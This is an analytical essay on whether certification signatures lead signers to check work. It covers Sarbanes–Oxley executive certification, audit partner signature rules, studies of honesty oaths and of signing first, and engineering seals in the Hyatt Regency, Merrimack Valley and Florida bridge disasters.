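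They objected to the null result because Bhattacharya and colleagues had compared each day's movement with an average that included the days being tested, which makes an unusual day look more ordinary. Bhattacharya and colleagues had also made no allowance for companies that announced their profits on the same dates. These are fair criticisms of the volatility test, but they don't show that investors found the oath reassuring. In his letter to the SEC enclosing the study, Griffin attributed the extra movement to uncertainty about what certification and the rest of the Act would cost. The summer was turbulent anyway, and WorldCom had admitted its false accounts two days before the order.

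The null result on the direction of prices is also uncertain. *CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2006) reported positive average abnormal returns for companies that certified by the deadline. The gains were larger for companies under investigation and for clients of Arthur Andersen, the auditor of both Enron and WorldCom. *SEC Ruling, Investor Confidence and Firm Valuation* (Bai, Hu and Hsiao, 2022) also found gains, among 833 companies. But its average price surprise is 125, on a scale where chance alone would rarely produce a value above 3 for a single company. This is probably a scaling error, so the study adds little evidence.

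Some of the disagreement comes from how predictable the oath was. Suppose investors thought that a company had a 2.3% chance of failing to certify, the actual rate among the 691, and that failing would cut its value by 10%. Certifying would then raise the share price by only about 0.23%, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary daily movements. Most of the companies that failed to certify were already in visible trouble, so the expected gain for a healthy company would have been even smaller. A gain of 1%, like the one Hirtle found, would require something like a 5% chance of failing to certify, with failure cutting the bank's value by a fifth. That seems possible for a bank in the summer of 2002 and much less likely for a supermarket chain.

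Even a large and undisputed price rise would show only what investors believed. They might have thought that executives had checked the accounts, or only that dishonest executives would be too afraid to sign. At HealthSouth, either belief would have been wrong. Prices also might not have moved at all if every executive had spent a week checking the figures and found nothing wrong.

### Reported profits after 2002

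The accounts themselves are better evidence of whether executives checked. A company's profit depends partly on estimates, such as how many customers will fail to pay. Accountants call the difference between profit and cash flow "accruals". Researchers estimate a company's normal accruals from its sales and assets, and treat unusually large departures from that estimate as a sign that managers may be adjusting the profit figure.

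Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008), in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods*, found that this kind of adjustment increased until 2002 and then declined. As it declined, managers turned more to real business decisions that raise reported profit, such as cutting the research budget or offering discounts in December to bring forward January's sales. RTI Surgical's early shipments would have been real business decisions of this sort if its customers had always agreed to them.

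That shift makes it harder to judge whether certification worked. An officer can truthfully certify accounts that correctly record a foolish discount. The accounts may have become more accurate without profit becoming a better guide to how the business was doing. Shareholders may even have ended up worse off, because cutting research can cost a company more than changing an estimate.

In her dissertation, *Has Sarbanes-Oxley improved quarterly financial reporting quality?* (2009), Mastrolia tested the certification provisions more directly by comparing abnormal accruals in quarterly reports before and after sections 302 and 906 took effect. Reporting improved at companies that had previously adjusted their profits most aggressively and got worse at those that had adjusted them least. She suggested that the two sections might restrain the most aggressive companies.

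Another possible explanation is that extreme results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. If a teacher sorts students by their marks in one exam, the bottom group will usually do better in the next and the top group worse, even if nobody has changed how they study. Companies sorted by their past accruals should show the same pattern, with improvement at one end and deterioration at the other, even if certification had no effect.

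Mastrolia's *Propensity To Just Meet or Beat Quarterly Earnings Forecasts* (2010) uses a measure that avoids this problem. A manager whose earnings are a cent per share short of analysts' forecasts has a strong reason to adjust the accounts to make up the difference, so a surplus of companies that only just meet their forecasts suggests manipulation. After sections 302 and 906 took effect, companies were less likely to only just meet or beat forecasts in the second, third and fourth quarters. Certification may have contributed to this, but so could almost anything else that made managers more cautious after 2002.

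A similar measure is how many companies report profits or losses close to zero. For years, far fewer companies than expected reported tiny losses and far more reported tiny profits, presumably because managers were adjusting the figures to turn small losses into profits. This pattern disappeared from annual accounts around the time of Sarbanes–Oxley. Chardonnens, Fiechter and Wallmeier (2022), in *The disappearance of the zero-earnings discontinuity*, consider two rival explanations, the dotcom boom and a gradual decline that had little to do with the Act.

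Quarterly profits are more informative here because auditors fully audit only the annual accounts. A quarterly report carries both Sarbanes–Oxley certifications but gets only an auditor's review, which consists mainly of asking questions and comparing figures (CFA Institute, *Earnings Releases Are No Substitute for 10-Qs*, 2025). If the officers' signatures had ended the bunching, it should have disappeared from both kinds of report. But *Prevalence of the Zero-Earnings Discontinuity in Quarterly Reported Earnings* (2025) found that in quarterly profits it shrank and then persisted until 2013. Auditors, or some other difference between the two kinds of report, therefore probably did more than certification to end the bunching in annual profits.

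The strongest claim for certification comes from India. The Companies Act 2013 required chief executives and finance chiefs to certify annual accounts but not quarterly results. Shette and Kuntluru's *Does CEO/CFO certification impact earnings quality?* (2025) compared the profits of 4,128 listed companies in the two years before the Act and the two years after.

They looked for rounding up. A manager whose company has made 298 million rupees may be tempted to find another 2 million, because 300 million sounds a good deal better. That changes the second digit from nine to zero, so rounding up leaves too many zeros and too few nines in second place. Benford's law, which describes how often each digit appears in many kinds of naturally occurring figures, gives the expected share for a second digit d:

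P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/(10 + d)) + log₁₀(1 + 1/(20 + d)) + … + log₁₀(1 + 1/(90 + d))

This comes to about 12.0% for zero and 8.5% for nine, so of 4,128 profit figures, roughly 494 should have a zero as the second digit and 351 should have a nine.

Annual profits departed significantly from these shares before the Act but not afterwards. Quarterly profits showed no improvement. Shette and Kuntluru concluded that certification improved the annual figures and recommended extending it to the quarterly ones.

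The design is clever, but the conclusion has two problems. A departure can drop from just above the threshold of statistical significance to just below it without changing much, so the change itself needs testing. And in India, as in the United States, annual accounts differ from quarterly results in more than certification.

| Profit figures | Do officers certify them under the new law? | Is a full audit required? | What happened after the law? |
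|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. annual | Yes | Yes | Bunching disappeared |
| U.S. quarterly | Yes | No | Bunching shrank but lasted until 2013 |
| Indian annual | Yes | Yes | Signs of rounding up faded |
| Indian quarterly | No | No | No improvement |

In both countries the annual figures improved more, although American officers were certifying the quarterly figures as well. Auditing could explain all four rows at least as well as certification could. The 2013 Act also replaced most of India's company law, including many of the rules for auditors, so auditors may have changed their behaviour when executives did. The comparison between the two countries isn't exact, because rounding up and bunching at zero are different habits, but it makes the Indian result much less persuasive as evidence that certification made accounts more reliable.

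### Who found the faults

None of these measures shows whether an executive examined anything. The most direct evidence comes from section 404 of Sarbanes–Oxley. It requires managers to assess the company's internal controls every year and, at larger companies, requires the outside auditor to give a separate opinion on them. Because managers and auditors examine the same controls, researchers can identify which of them found each fault.

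Bedard and Graham (2011), in *Detection and Severity Classifications of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404 Internal Control Deficiencies*, found that auditors, not management, had detected about three quarters of the deficiencies. Managers often rated the deficiencies they had found themselves as less severe than the auditors did. The rating matters because a company must publicly disclose only the most serious category, material weaknesses, so a manager can keep a deficiency out of the annual report by giving it a lower rating.

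The officers at such companies were already certifying under section 302 that they had evaluated their controls. If those evaluations had been thorough, the auditors should have had less left to find. The count may somewhat understate what managers found, since section 404 concerns controls at the end of the year, and a fault that a manager found in March and fixed by June might not be counted. Some managers may also have left the testing to the auditors, since the company was paying them to do it anyway. That would be a sensible way to divide the work, but the officers would then be relying on the auditors' checks when they signed.

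Rice and Weber (2012), in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, studied companies that had to correct their published accounts because of errors later linked to weak controls. Only a minority of these companies had reported a control weakness while their accounts were wrong, and that proportion fell over time.

A weakness is easy to see once an error has been corrected, and some of these officers may honestly have thought their controls were sound. The sample also leaves out companies whose controls worked, so we can't use it to estimate how often clean reports are wrong in general. It does show that when controls had failed badly enough to produce false accounts, there was usually no official warning. The auditors share the blame, since they too had given the controls a clean opinion at many of these companies.

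### Why nobody can isolate the signature

Besides requiring certification, Sarbanes–Oxley created a board to oversee auditors, barred auditors from selling many consulting services to the companies they audited, and required the reports on internal controls. Arthur Andersen was collapsing, and executives had just seen the heads of Enron and WorldCom publicly disgraced. Any of these could have made finance departments more careful, and they all affected public companies at about the same time.

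The revenue threshold in Order 4-460 offered a way around this problem for only about nine weeks after the order. After that, companies on both sides of the threshold had to certify. Researchers could study share prices over that period, but it was less than one quarter, far too short to show whether a company's accounts had improved.

Companies that chose to certify are also a poor comparison. *Do Ceo/Cfo Certifications Provide a Signal of Credible Financial Reporting?* (2014) reports that companies with a voluntary certificate were less likely to inflate their profits. But honest executives have the least to fear from signing, so we would expect this difference even if signing changed nobody's behaviour. A compulsory certificate also loses most of its value as a signal of honesty, because dishonest executives have to sign too.

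It is still reasonable to conclude that managers adjusted profits through accounting estimates less after 2002, and that the reforms as a whole probably contributed. Certification may have played a part, most plausibly by making executives set up and question a system of controls they had previously ignored. But the evidence on who found the faults suggests that auditors did most of the checking, and the record of quarterly profits suggests that officers' signatures were not enough without an audit. Measuring the effect of a signature alone would require a rule that changed little else, such as one requiring audit partners to sign in their own names.

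## Does signing in one's own name change behaviour when nothing else changes?

Every company audit has an engagement partner, the senior accountant who leads the team and takes responsibility for its opinion on the accounts. In the United States, she signs that opinion in her firm's name, such as "Deloitte" or "KPMG". Many other countries require her to sign in her own name. When a country introduces this rule, the same partner keeps doing the same job, so the effect of her signature is easier to isolate than the effect of executives' certifications, which arrived with many other reforms.

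Researchers can't observe audit quality directly, so they infer it from the accounts the auditor approved, often using abnormal accruals, as in the studies of executives' certificates. If partners check harder once they have to sign, abnormal accruals should shrink.

### Signature rules in Britain and the Netherlands

British audit partners had to sign in their own names for financial years ending in April 2009 or later. Carcello and Li (2013), in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, compared British companies' accounts from the years before and after the rule took effect. Abnormal accruals fell, and companies became less likely to meet an earnings threshold. Auditors issued more qualified reports, in which they object to something in the accounts, and reported profits became more informative to investors. Audit fees also rose. Comparisons with matched companies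 in the United States and elsewhere in Europe generally supported the conclusion that British audits had improved.

Carcello and Li, in an excerpt reprinted in Posner's *PCAOB May Soon Require that Engagement Partners be Named in Audit Report*, suggest that accountable partners might do more work, look for more persuasive evidence, take more care or report more cautiously. The higher fees are consistent with partners doing more work, but partners may also have charged more because they thought a lawsuit was more likely.

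The timing makes the British result hard to interpret. Bédard, Brousseau and Sirois (2024) point out in *Engagement partner identification format and audit quality* that other requirements of the same Companies Act were coming into force and that the 2008 financial crisis had just hit. Foreign companies are a good comparison only if these events affected them in much the same way.

*The facade of accountability* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion about the same rule. It compared British companies with companies in four European markets that had adopted partner signatures earlier, and found that abnormal accruals and the use of real business decisions to raise reported profit both rose in Britain after the rule. The study concludes that companies used the signature as a symbol of rigour while continuing to manipulate their profits. That is possible, but accounting figures can't show managers'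 motives.

The Netherlands also made partners sign. *What's in a Name?* (Cunningham, Li and colleagues, 2019) reports that a 2014 study by Blay and others found no substantial change in the quality of Dutch audits. Blay's team, like Carcello and Li, used companies in other countries as the comparison. These three studies of two signature rules found an improvement, a deterioration and no change. Comparisons between countries can mislead, because anything that affects one country's companies more than another's that year can look like an effect of the signature.

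### Naming American partners

The American rule let researchers compare companies within one country. In 2009 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Sarbanes–Oxley had created to oversee auditors, suggested that audit partners sign their own names. It expected "the act of signing itself" to make them feel more accountable. Audit firms objected that naming partners in the report could expose them to personal liability under section 11 of the Securities Act, the provision that cost WorldCom's directors so much money.

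The board made concessions in stages. Under the final rule, which applied to audit reports issued from 31 January 2017, the partner still signs only the firm's name. The firm discloses her name on a separate form, which it can file with the board up to 35 days after the report first appears in an SEC filing.

Cunningham and colleagues, one of whom also co-wrote the British study, examined between 2,203 and 3,226 companies, depending on the measure. They first compared each company's last audit before the rule with its first audit under it. The rule appeared to have worked on two of the three main measures, as abnormal accruals fell and so did a score that estimates the risk of misstated accounts. But fees rose, and auditors' opinions on internal controls seemed to become less accurate.

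A gain of this kind may have nothing to do with the rule. Suppose, using invented figures, that abnormal accruals fall from 6% of assets to 5% at companies whose partners the rule has just made public. If they also fall from 6% to 5% at companies whose partners were public already, something else must have lowered them at both, perhaps a calmer economy. Researchers allow for this by subtracting one change from the other:

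effect of the rule = change at affected companies − change at comparison companies

Here the effect is −1 − (−1), or zero. If accruals at the comparison companies had fallen only to 5.8%, the effect would be −0.8 percentage points. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule. Nobody can verify that assumption, but it is more plausible if the two groups were moving together beforehand, as they were on nearly all of the measures Cunningham and colleagues tested.

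One of their comparison groups was made up of large companies that had already named the partner in published material from their annual shareholders' meetings. Another was made up of companies whose auditors had signed their reports in the seven months before the rule took effect. Against these groups, eight of nine measures of audit quality showed no significant effect. The exception was how quickly companies recognised bad news in their profits, and researchers disagree about whether the usual test measures that properly. Fees rose by about 4% compared with the companies that had named their partners early, but did not rise significantly compared with the other group. The results on accruals, misstatement risk and fees were also insignificant when the team used British companies for comparison.

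The American study was large enough to detect an effect as big as the one Carcello and Li estimated for Britain. Their estimate for abnormal accruals was −0.041, while the equivalent 95% confidence interval for the American rule, using the companies that had named their partners early, ran from −0.019 to 0.014. The American rule therefore probably had a much smaller effect, if it had any. Accruals showed some signs of falling at companies with weak controls or a high risk of lawsuits, where a partner has more to lose, but the other measures did not consistently show the same pattern.

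Dao, Xu and Liu (2019), in *Impact of the disclosure of audit engagement partners on audit quality*, concluded that the American rule had improved audits, because abnormal accruals were lower after it and auditors were more likely to detect serious weaknesses in internal controls. But Bédard and colleagues list this study among those that compared American companies in different periods, and in such comparisons a general trend can look like an effect of the rule.

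Bédard and colleagues' own study used three Canadian rules introduced over ten years. From December 2008, auditors in Quebec had to put the partner's permit number on their reports. Later, the American form applied to Canadian companies also listed in the United States, and a third rule put the partner's name in the audit reports of Canadian companies not listed there. Each rule left out some Canadian companies, which could serve as a comparison.

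The researchers tested the short-term effect of each rule and the long-term effect of the permit number, using eight measures of audit quality each time. Of the 32 results, three were significant, all favourable. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce one or two significant results among 32 independent tests, though some of those would normally be unfavourable. The Canadian study is therefore consistent with a small benefit in particular cases but gives little support to a general one.

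### Does a signature add anything to a name?

The American and Canadian rules required the partner to be named but did not require a personal signature, so signing might still have an effect that naming does not. *The Effect of an Auditor Identity Disclosure Requirement on Audit Quality* (2019) tested this in an experimental market. Auditors misreported most when they faced neither requirement, less when they had to disclose their names, and least when they also had to sign. The effects came from participants who were more sensitive to social norms.

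*Audit reporting standards data from experimental markets* (2025) describes a similar experiment in more detail but doesn't give results. Students at Florida State University played managers selling an asset, auditors reporting its value and investors buying it. Auditors bid against one another for the managers' business. When an asset was worth little, the auditor could report this truthfully or report a high value, which would transfer money from the investor to the manager who had hired her.

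An auditor in that game decides whether to lie, whereas an engineer who rubber-stamps her staff's drawings may believe they are right but hasn't checked them. A signature could therefore discourage lying in the laboratory without making anyone check more carefully at work. Practising auditors may also react differently from students. Dao and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Cianci and others in which audit partners made more aggressive judgments about writing down assets when they had to be named or had to sign.

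### What if the signers were already accountable?

The audit firms predicted that naming partners would not improve audits. They argued that partners already had a reputation to protect, worked under their firms' quality controls and faced inspections by the oversight board. Partners could also face lawsuits and personal penalties.

Aobdia and Petacchi, in *Consequences of Low-Quality Audits for Engagement Partners*, studied a period when the public could not tell which American partner had led which audit. When a company had to correct its published accounts, it often got a new partner, and sometimes the old partner's other clients did too. Those clients may not have known about the correction, which suggests that the audit firms themselves were moving partners whose audits had failed.

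Another possibility is that few people paid attention to the names. Cunningham and colleagues cite early work in which Doxey and others found no significant trading in a company's shares around the time its auditor filed the form, even when the partner had changed. Partners are unlikely to worry much about being named on a government website if investors ignore the names.

The Canadian results count somewhat against the firms' explanation. Bédard and colleagues expected Canadian partners, who were less heavily regulated than American ones, to have more room to improve, but found little improvement there either. Although less regulated, those partners still belonged to an inspected profession, so the study can't show what would happen to signers whom nobody supervises.

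If the firms are right, naming should matter more in professions where signers are less accountable already. In the earlier example of the engineer's drawings, a negligence standard makes an $800 check worthwhile once the chance of someone tracing a missed error to the signer exceeds 8%. If that chance is already 30%, a signature that raises it to 35% doesn't change the engineer's behaviour, because she has good reason to check anyway. If it is 3% because her office keeps no record of who approved what, a signature that raises it to 10% makes the check worthwhile. None of the audit studies tests this prediction. Any effect also depends on someone finding the error, because an undiscovered error can't be traced to anyone.

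### The "signing first" experiments

For several years, psychologists seemed to have good evidence that signing makes people more honest. In 2012, Lisa Shu and four colleagues reported that people lied less on a form if they signed a declaration of honesty at the top, before filling it in, than if they signed at the bottom. They thought signing first made people think about ethics before they had a chance to cheat.

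In one experiment, 101 people had five minutes to solve 20 maths puzzles, earning a dollar for each one solved. They threw away their worksheets and reported their scores on a mock tax form, unaware that the researchers could match each worksheet to its owner. Of those who signed the form at the bottom, 79% overstated their scores, compared with 37% of those who signed at the top. A smaller experiment with 60 people gave a similar result.

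The paper also included a field study of 13,488 customers of a car insurer, who had to report their odometer readings. Customers who signed at the top of the form reported driving about 26,100 miles since their previous report, while those who signed at the bottom reported about 23,700. Since insurers may charge more for higher mileage, the researchers took the higher figure as a sign of honesty. Governments in several countries tried to apply the finding.

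Kristal, Whillans and colleagues (2020), in *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty*, ran six new studies with 5,794 participants and found no benefit from signing first. The last study directly repeated the puzzle experiment with 1,235 people, about twelve times the original number. All five researchers who wrote the 2012 paper co-wrote this one. The team also reported that, before the insurance experiment began, the cars in one group had average odometer readings about 15,000 miles higher than those in the other. This should not have happened if the insurer had assigned thousands of customers to the groups at random.

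In August 2021 the behavioural scientists who write the blog Data Colada presented evidence that someone had fabricated the insurance data. One clue, quoted in *A scandal in Tedhemia* (2021), a post on a statistics blog, was that about half the entries appeared to be copies of the others, in a different font, with a random number between 0 and 1,000 added to disguise them. The journal retracted the paper that year. In a later post, *Data Falsificada (Part 1)* (2023), Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson alleged that someone else had tampered with the puzzle experiment by moving rows of the spreadsheet from one group to another.

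The retraction removes the evidence for signing at the top, but certification signatures normally go at the bottom, so the more relevant comparison is between signing at the bottom and not signing at all. Kristal and colleagues mention two experiments that made this comparison, and neither found a difference. One was the discredited puzzle experiment. The other was a dice game with 444 people in six groups, and Kristal and colleagues rightly say that this is not enough to settle the question.

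A positive result in *Collective Honesty?* is even less secure. Two of the 20 people who signed at the top of a form overstated their scores, compared with nine of the 23 who did not sign. If one more signer had overstated their score, the difference would not have been statistically significant.

### Honesty oaths

Research on honesty oaths gives better evidence on whether a promise can change behaviour. In *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?*, the share of dishonest messages in a game fell from 56% to 41% when future managers were offered a truth-telling oath to sign, but the difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* reports that oaths reduced dishonesty slightly across seven studies, by an average of 0.13 standard deviations, although in one of them the oath increased it.

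*I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2024) is the largest test. The researchers recruited 21,506 people in Britain and the United States to play a tax game. Participants earned money in a sorting task and reported how much they had made. The researchers deducted 35% of the reported amount for the Red Cross, so participants could keep more by reporting less. Most first agreed to one of 21 oaths, and a comparison group took none. The table gives the results for the comparison group and five of the oaths.

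| Oath | Average share of income reported | Participants who under-reported |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 31.3% |
| To give honest information in the study | 85.0% | 27.5% |
| The same, sworn on the participant's honour | 84.5% | 28.1% |
| The same, to earn fellow citizens' trust | 82.7% | 28.8% |
| The same, adding that the study forbids misreporting | 89.4% | 21.5% |
| To give honest information when reporting income from the sorting task | 89.7% | 18.5% |

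Ten of the 21 oaths significantly increased the share of income that people reported, by an estimated 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points. The oath that named the exact act worked best. Swearing on one's honour, the most ceremonial wording in the table, worked no better than the plain promise.

This suggests but doesn't quite prove that better wording works. The plain promise did not differ significantly from no oath, but none of the other oaths was significantly better than the plain promise once Zickfeld and colleagues allowed for the number of comparisons. A larger study of two or three wordings could settle the question.

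They also tested whether effort mattered by having some participants tick a box to accept the oath and others retype it. People who ticked the box reported 85.8% of their income on average, almost the same as the 86.7% reported by people who retyped the oath. Retyping did help with the most successful oath, raising the share from 86.9% to 92.4%. This gives some support to the idea that a slow, deliberate act affects people more than a click, but perhaps only when the words tell them exactly what they are promising.

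If the same holds for certification signatures, signing "I compared the load figures with the site survey" should work better than signing "these drawings are correct". But the participants were reporting their own earnings, so they only had to resist temptation and had no one else's work to check.

### Answering for the process or the result

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed psychological research on accountability, meaning the expectation that one will have to explain one's decisions to someone else. They examined when it reduces bias, makes no difference or makes bias worse, and concluded that it works best when people learn about it before they form an opinion. It also helps if the audience is well informed, cares about accuracy, wants to know how people reached their decision and has a legitimate reason to ask. People should not know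 what the audience wants to hear, because they may then simply agree with it.

Many certification signatures do not meet several of these conditions. An engineer, for example, usually signs after her staff have finished the drawings, when she may already think they are fine. She also knows that her client and employer want her to approve them. *Do the Right Thing*, an experiment with advertising professionals, found that accountability can lead managers to emphasise information acceptable to the people they answer to, even when other information is more accurate.

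Outcome accountability, such as strict liability, means answering for how the work turned out. Process accountability means answering for how the work was done, and negligence is closer to this kind.

Whether people must explain their results or how they made their decisions can affect honesty as well as effort. In an experiment by Pitesa and Thau, described in *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency*, people made simulated investments on someone else's behalf. Those who expected to explain the outcome of their choices took more risks likely to benefit themselves at the other person's expense. Those who expected to explain how they had decided behaved less selfishly.

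*The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* (Sharon, Drach-Zahavy and Srulovici, 2022) combined nine experiments and found no overall difference in performance between people who answered for the outcome of their work and people who answered for the process. Those who answered for the process did better in simple tasks, by 0.96 standard deviations, while those who answered for the outcome did better in complex tasks, by 0.48. One explanation is that having to justify every step overloads people whose task is already difficult.

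The evidence is too weak to support applying this to certification, where it would mean that a clerk comparing invoices with delivery notes should answer for following the procedure, and an engineer judging an unusual bridge should answer for whether it stands up. Results varied widely even among tasks of similar complexity, and only three of the nine experiments involved simple ones. The table of samples also appears to contain mistakes. It lists one experiment with nobody in the process group, and its participants add up to 1,362 instead of the stated 1,080. All nine experiments took place in laboratories, mostly with students, and the tasks included forecasting, negotiating a sale and thinking up product ideas. None asked people to find mistakes in someone else's work.

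## Do engineers check the work they seal?

Engineers may seal only work they directed themselves, which is a stricter rule than executives face. A finance chief, for example, may certify accounts that hundreds of other people prepared. An engineer's seal should therefore be the certification signature most likely to mean that a competent person checked the work.

### What a seal asserts

An engineer who seals drawings makes two statements, according to *What a PE Says with their Signature and Stamp* (2023), a guide from the National Society of Professional Engineers. She states that she prepared the drawings or that others prepared them under her responsible charge. She also certifies that the work is competent and meets the professional standard of care, which is the care and skill that engineers ordinarily use on similar work at the same time and place. This is a negligence standard, so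 her seal doesn't guarantee that the design will never fail.

Responsible charge means direct control and personal supervision, as it does under the Alabama rules, so reviewing drawings that someone else has finished does not count as responsible charge. The engineer can leave decisions to others if she supervises them and has authority to overrule them. Before sealing, she should have contributed to the drawings while her staff were preparing them, reviewed the final version, had the power to change it, and understood and recorded where the data came from. Most people would call only the review of the final version checking.

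Such strict requirements make sense because some errors can't be seen in finished drawings. A reader can confirm that a beam is strong enough for the load written beside it, but she can't see that a junior colleague copied the load from a different bridge. Omissions are even harder to spot because nothing on the page points to them. But an engineer who took part in the design knows which figures were guesses.

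But taking part also makes her a worse critic, because she is likely to find her own reasoning convincing when she rereads it. A rule that makes the signer a co-author therefore does not provide an independent check. The society's guide also allows an engineer to take over a colleague's project and seal it, provided that she reviews all the calculations as well as the drawings, assembles a complete file and can endorse the design.

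Plan stamping is sealing plans that the engineer neither prepared nor supervised. Licensing boards treat it as misconduct even if the plans contain no errors, because the engineer falsely certifies that she was in responsible charge. It is also easier to prove than most false certifications. A board doesn't have to find a design error or establish what she knew about the loads, since she certainly knows whether she supervised the work. The offence does not cover an engineer who ran the project from the start and then sealed the final drawings without reading them, though she may be negligent.

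A board can revoke an engineer's licence, and clients or injured people can sue her. The society warns that a firm's general liability insurance usually doesn't cover sealed work, and recommends separate professional liability insurance. It also says that she is liable only for the work she has identified as hers. Large projects divide the design among several engineers and contractors, so an error can occur where one person's work meets another's.

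### The Hyatt Regency walkways

On 17 July 1981, two walkways fell into the crowded lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, Missouri, killing 114 people and injuring more than 200. The fourth-floor walkway hung from the roof on steel rods, with the second-floor walkway directly below it. The failure began where the rods passed through the beams of the upper walkway.

The structural engineers had drawn a single long rod at each hanging point, running from the roof through the fourth-floor beam to the second-floor beam, with a nut supporting each beam from below. The rod would have been awkward to make because a long stretch of it needed a screw thread to bring the upper nut into place. The steel fabricator's drawings replaced it with two shorter rods, one from the roof to the fourth-floor beam and another from that beam to the second-floor beam.

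Suppose that each walkway puts a load P on each hanging point.

| | One continuous rod | Two separate rods |
|---|---|---|
| Load on the nut under the fourth-floor beam | P | 2P |
| Load on the nut under the second-floor beam | P | P |
| Load in the rod above the fourth floor | 2P | 2P |

With one rod, the lower walkway pulls directly on the rod, and the nut under the fourth-floor beam supports only the upper walkway. With two rods, the lower walkway hangs from the upper one, so the same nut has to hold up both. Similarly, if two people were hanging from a rope and the lower one let go and grabbed the other's ankles, the upper person's grip would have to hold twice as much. The total load on the rope would stay the same, as did the load on the roof, which may be why the new arrangement looked harmless.

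Investigators from the National Bureau of Standards, a federal laboratory, found that even the original connection would have had only about 60% of the strength the city's building code required. Doubling the load reduced that to about 30%. Nobody had adequately checked the connection before the change or calculated what the change would do. The investigators thought the original version would probably have held that night, despite breaking the code.

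Jack Gillum, who headed the structural engineering firm, had sealed the structural drawings, and Daniel Duncan managed the project for him. The fabricator sent the firm its shop drawings, which show workers how to cut and assemble the steel, and the firm returned them with its review stamp. One of the firm's technicians had noticed that the shop drawings replaced one rod with two, and he asked Duncan about it. Duncan had the training to work out the effect of the change, but he told the technician that the two arrangements were basically the same without doing the calculation.

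Missouri's licensing board brought a case against both men, who argued that engineers customarily left the design of such connections to the fabricator. In 1985, an administrative judge found them guilty of gross negligence, misconduct and unprofessional conduct, and they lost their Missouri licences. A state appeals court upheld the decision in 1988. Under Missouri law, an engineer who sealed plans was personally and professionally responsible for them unless he expressly disclaimed responsibility for some part. Gillum had not done so, and he could not pass that responsibility to Duncan or the fabricator.

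The court understood gross negligence as conscious indifference to a professional duty, which is worse than an ordinary slip but does not require knowing that the design is wrong. If the standard had required that knowledge, both men might have kept their licences, because they did not realise how weak the connection was. The seal had not made Gillum examine the connection, but it allowed him to be held responsible for it.

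### Gas plans that nobody had to seal

The Merrimack Valley explosions of 13 September 2018 resulted from a project that had no engineer's seal. They damaged 131 buildings in and around Lawrence, Massachusetts, killed one person and sent at least 21 to hospital. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport and pipeline accidents, described the cause in *Natural Gas Distribution System Project Development and Review* (2018).

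Columbia Gas was replacing an old cast-iron main with a plastic one. Pressure regulators reduced the gas from about 75 pounds per square inch to about half a pound before it reached people's homes. They adjusted the flow based on the pressure in the old main, which was measured through sensing lines. When a crew disconnected that main, its pressure fell and the regulators opened wider. This couldn't raise the pressure in the disconnected main, so they kept opening until high-pressure gas was flowing freely into the neighbourhood.

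The plans did not mention the sensing lines. The field engineer who wrote the plans had no professional engineer's licence, and he told investigators that he had not looked at the drawings that showed the lines. The Meter and Regulation department kept the maps of the lines, but it reviewed projects only when needed, and the field engineer did not think this one affected it. He had overlooked the lines himself, yet he decided whether the department that knew about them would see the plans. The Engineering and Construction departments reviewed and approved the plans without noticing the omission.

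Massachusetts law exempted public utilities from using licensed engineers for this work, and most other states had similar exemptions. The NTSB judged that a review by every department, together with a professional engineer's seal, "would likely have identified the omission". It recommended that Massachusetts end the exemption and that Columbia Gas's parent company adopt both safeguards.

This is a reasonable judgment, but it doesn't separate the effect of the seal from that of the fuller review. Meter and Regulation had the maps, so it might have caught the omission even if no one had sealed the plans. A licensed engineer who read only the finished package might have sealed it with the same omission. An engineer truly in responsible charge should have asked how the regulators would measure pressure once the old main was gone. That is a good argument for requiring more than a final reading.

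Other precautions were missing besides the seal. Until about four years earlier, Columbia Gas had required a technician to monitor the pressure with a gauge during this kind of work, ready to act if something went wrong. The company could not explain why it had dropped this requirement.

### The Florida bridge and its independent reviewer

Unlike the gas project, the pedestrian bridge at Florida International University had both an engineer of record, who took professional responsibility for the design, and an independent review certified by a second firm. On 15 March 2018, before the bridge was finished, its 174-foot main span fell onto a road in Miami. One worker and five people in vehicles died, according to the NTSB's *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street* (2019).

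The span failed at a joint where a diagonal and a vertical member met the deck. FIGG Bridge Engineers, the design firm, had underestimated the load on this joint and overestimated its strength. Florida required an independent review because the bridge was complex. The reviewer was supposed to verify the design with its own analysis, which should have had a good chance of catching both mistakes.

FIGG hired the engineering firm Louis Berger to do the review. Louis Berger first proposed a fee of $110,000, but the two firms settled on $61,000 and a shorter schedule. Louis Berger analysed the bridge as it would stand once completed, but not the joints or the construction stages. It nevertheless certified that it had done the review. The bridge collapsed at a joint during construction. The NTSB called the review incomplete and the firm unqualified to perform it.

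The fee may not have caused the omission, since a firm that lacked the right qualifications might have missed the error at the higher price too. But the arrangement gave nobody a strong reason to insist on a thorough review. The designer chose the reviewer and negotiated its fee, and the certificate the state received did not make the gaps obvious. A letter listing the parts of the bridge that the reviewer had not analysed would have been more useful.

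Two days before the collapse, people on the project photographed cracks three to four inches deep near the joint, which gave FIGG's engineers one more chance to catch the error. They concluded that the bridge was safe. On the day it fell, a crew was tightening the steel rods inside the diagonal member while cars passed underneath.

### What three disasters can show

The hotel and bridge collapses each show that a seal does not guarantee a proper check. They also show how checking can fail when several people sign. At the hotel, the fabricator and the engineers each left a calculation to the other. For the Florida bridge, a second firm reviewed the design but did not check the critical part.

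We can't tell from any of this how often engineers seal work they have not checked, because nobody investigates the errors that engineers correct before sealing. Suppose engineers are about to seal 10,000 designs, 200 of which contain a serious error. If they catch 190 of those errors before sealing, ten dangerous designs remain. Anyone who studied only the resulting collapses would find a seal on every design and might conclude that seals are useless, even though checking had removed 95% of the errors.

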